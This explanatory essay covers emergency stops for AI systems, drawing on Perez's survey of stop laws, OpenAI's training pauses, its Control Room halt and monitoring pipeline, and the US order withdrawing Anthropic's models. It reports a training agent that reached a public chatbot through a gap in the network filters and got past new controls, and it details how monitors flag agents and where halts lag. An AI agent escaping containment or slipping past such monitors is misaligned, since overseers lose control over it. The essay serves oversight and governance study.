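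None of the five pauses ended the company's development of new models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping.

OpenAI had promised more than a partial hold. Its voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra's hacking abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, as the company's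 wording suggests, it began before OpenAI reached that conclusion, so the promise cannot have triggered it.

Some Astra training also continued under the new security rules. This may be consistent with the promise, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, but a company could specify safeguards in a document within days. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

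The September pause had a better condition for resuming because it was tied to a particular fault. An agent in a training run had reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network filters. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe because the model could not reach the live internet and monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that work would stay paused until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system with further simulated attacks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added two independent layers of blocking.

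Attack tests can show only that the testers found no other gap. On August 18, OpenAI described new controls designed so that one compromised job or service could not reach the internet by itself, but the September agent got through them about a month later.

### Thirty minutes to decide and 35 seconds to halt

OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a fragment of text). The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Under the August rules, the teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

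This rule rightly calls for a stop when there is doubt, but a person still has to carry it out. If nobody answers the page, the job keeps running, whereas a factory's safety relay stops the machine when a signal fails to arrive. A safer version would halt the job automatically after 30 minutes unless somebody had marked the alert as false.

In September, monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run stopped at least an hour and 45 minutes late. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a system meant to stop the run automatically had failed. OpenAI now says its monitors automatically stop the job, as well as paging the security team, when they detect a model on the live internet.

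The halt itself is much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The computers that generate the output check whether each job still has permission to run. They store the answer for a short time to avoid checking constantly, so a job can continue briefly after losing permission. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

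Like a good factory stop, the design works even if a researcher's program has no working stop function. It also stops output if Control Room itself fails, much as a severed cable stops a machine.

Even short delays matter when many agents are running. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. In 35 seconds, that many agents do as much work as one agent does in 97 hours. They do 5,000 hours of work in 30 minutes and 25,000 in two and a half hours. If a team took the full 30 minutes to decide, eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten the total delay by only about 2%, so deciding faster would help much more.

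Control Room takes only the first of the four steps, stopping the output. This is often enough for a research job in an isolated environment, because there should be little outside it to cancel or repair. But before a public release, OpenAI's staff use new models for ordinary work, where the models have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Stopping a model there would not recall a message it had sent or reverse a change it had made to the code.

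### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from OpenAI. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) base their reports of the September pause on the company's account, so they add no independent evidence that training stopped.

Some of the claims are still credible. A company has little reason to invent a security failure or a slow response to one, so OpenAI's account of its September mistakes deserves more trust than its assurances about the repairs. There is also some independent evidence about the July break-in, because Hugging Face saw the intrusion in its own systems and METR investigated it with another research organization, Redwood Research. Neither source shows whether the later halts work as described.

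The monitoring is also hard to assess from outside. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much activity is not monitored.

An outside evaluator could test the 35-second claim with unannounced drills, timing each halt with equipment that OpenAI's software cannot alter. The halt would have to succeed 59 times in a row to meet the 95% standard applied to judgments like Petrov's. The evaluator would also need a complete list of jobs, since a drill would not test any job missing from the central system. Outside evaluators may get such access. According to Perez, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed the company in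 September to a proposal to base outside evaluators inside AI laboratories.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

Governments can also order a halt. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

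The order covered only one group of users, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Those who lost access included the American defenders for whom Anthropic had prepared Mythos. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Factory designers face the same problem when they decide how much each emergency stop button should stop, but they can decide before an emergency occurs.

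The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Outsiders could not judge whether the stop was justified, because they had only the two sides' accounts.

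The models came back in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Perez praises this as a structured reopening, a step almost entirely missing from existing stop rules. The evidence for reopening was limited, however, because blocking one known bypass does not show how many others remained.

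OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request that summer, also under protest. The request was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order issued a week before the Anthropic directive recognized the risks of advanced models but did not establish who may order a company to withdraw one.

### Article 14 and other stop laws

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, which are classified mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

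The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws.

Perez objects that the provision leaves open who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, what to do if the system resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. For example, the purchasing agent's maker could argue that the agent is in a safe state once it stops producing output, while the manufacturer could argue that it is not safe until somebody has canceled the midnight program. The provision also sets no conditions for restarting, whereas machinery standards at least require a deliberate reset.

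Article 14 also suits laboratories poorly. A model in training usually has no assigned use that would make it high-risk, even if it is capable enough to break out of its test environment. The Act separately requires the leading developers to adopt a safety policy, as Fortune notes, but each company drafts its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and California law, applies to models used outside the company and only in some cases to internal ones.

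Perez surveyed forty AI laws, guidelines and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stop requirements. None fully explains how different parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. South Korea has a provision for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The US Congress has created no general power to stop AI systems, though a member introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

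Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent. The proposals also include emergency authority to order a halt at the level of cloud servers and other infrastructure, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to obtain the evidence that justifies a stop. The last seems the most urgent, because the others depend on knowing when to use them.

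### The incidents that nobody stopped

Perez also examined how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He started with about 1,400 incidents and had two language models from different companies classify each one independently, following rules he had set in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents for analysis, and in about 80% of them nobody had stopped the system.

The study also identified what was missing when a stop had been possible but did not happen. It was mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of harm to information, the economy or society, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. If this pattern is right, a law that gives officials more power to order stops would do little about agents unless someone also builds the means to stop them.

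Fixing the rules in advance prevented Perez from adjusting the categories to suit the results. Using two models also guards against the quirks of either one. But both models depend on the information available about each incident, and they may have similar tendencies from similar training data. One inaccurate news story could mislead both, and their agreement would hide the error. People could check for such errors by classifying a random sample of incidents from the original evidence.

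The 80% figure also does not measure how often stops fail, because a quick stop may keep an incident out of the news. Suppose people promptly stop half of 10,000 malfunctions, and 2% of the stopped ones and 8% of the others become public. The record will then contain 100 stopped incidents and 400 unstopped ones, or 80% unstopped, even though people stopped half of all the malfunctions. Some harms, such as a false story that has already spread, also leave nothing to stop by the time anyone notices.

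### The case against easy stops

When AI systems are easier to stop, people stop them by mistake more often, as happens with escalators. Halting a training run by mistake mainly wastes time and money, but halting an agent halfway through a payroll could leave some employees paid twice and others not at all.

False alarms could soon outnumber real ones. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 jobs a day, one job in 10,000 breaks out, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Over ten days there would be about ten false alarms and one real one. Halting only the flagged job for an hour each time would cause little disruption. But if each alarm paused all the laboratory's most advanced training for 11 days, as happened in September, the training would never resume, because new alarms would arrive about once a day.

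Attackers and competitors could also exploit a stop that is easy to trigger. Anyone who can imitate a breakout could set off an automatic halt, and a company could report a rival's model as dangerous to get it withdrawn. The risk is greatest for Perez's proposed power over infrastructure, because the cloud provider running the dangerous agent may also run hospital software.

A stop that interrupts more should therefore require more evidence. One unresolved alert is enough to halt one research job. Withdrawing a model from everyone should require evidence that somebody outside the dispute can examine. There may be no time for that in an emergency, but the order could expire after a few days unless the government produces the evidence.
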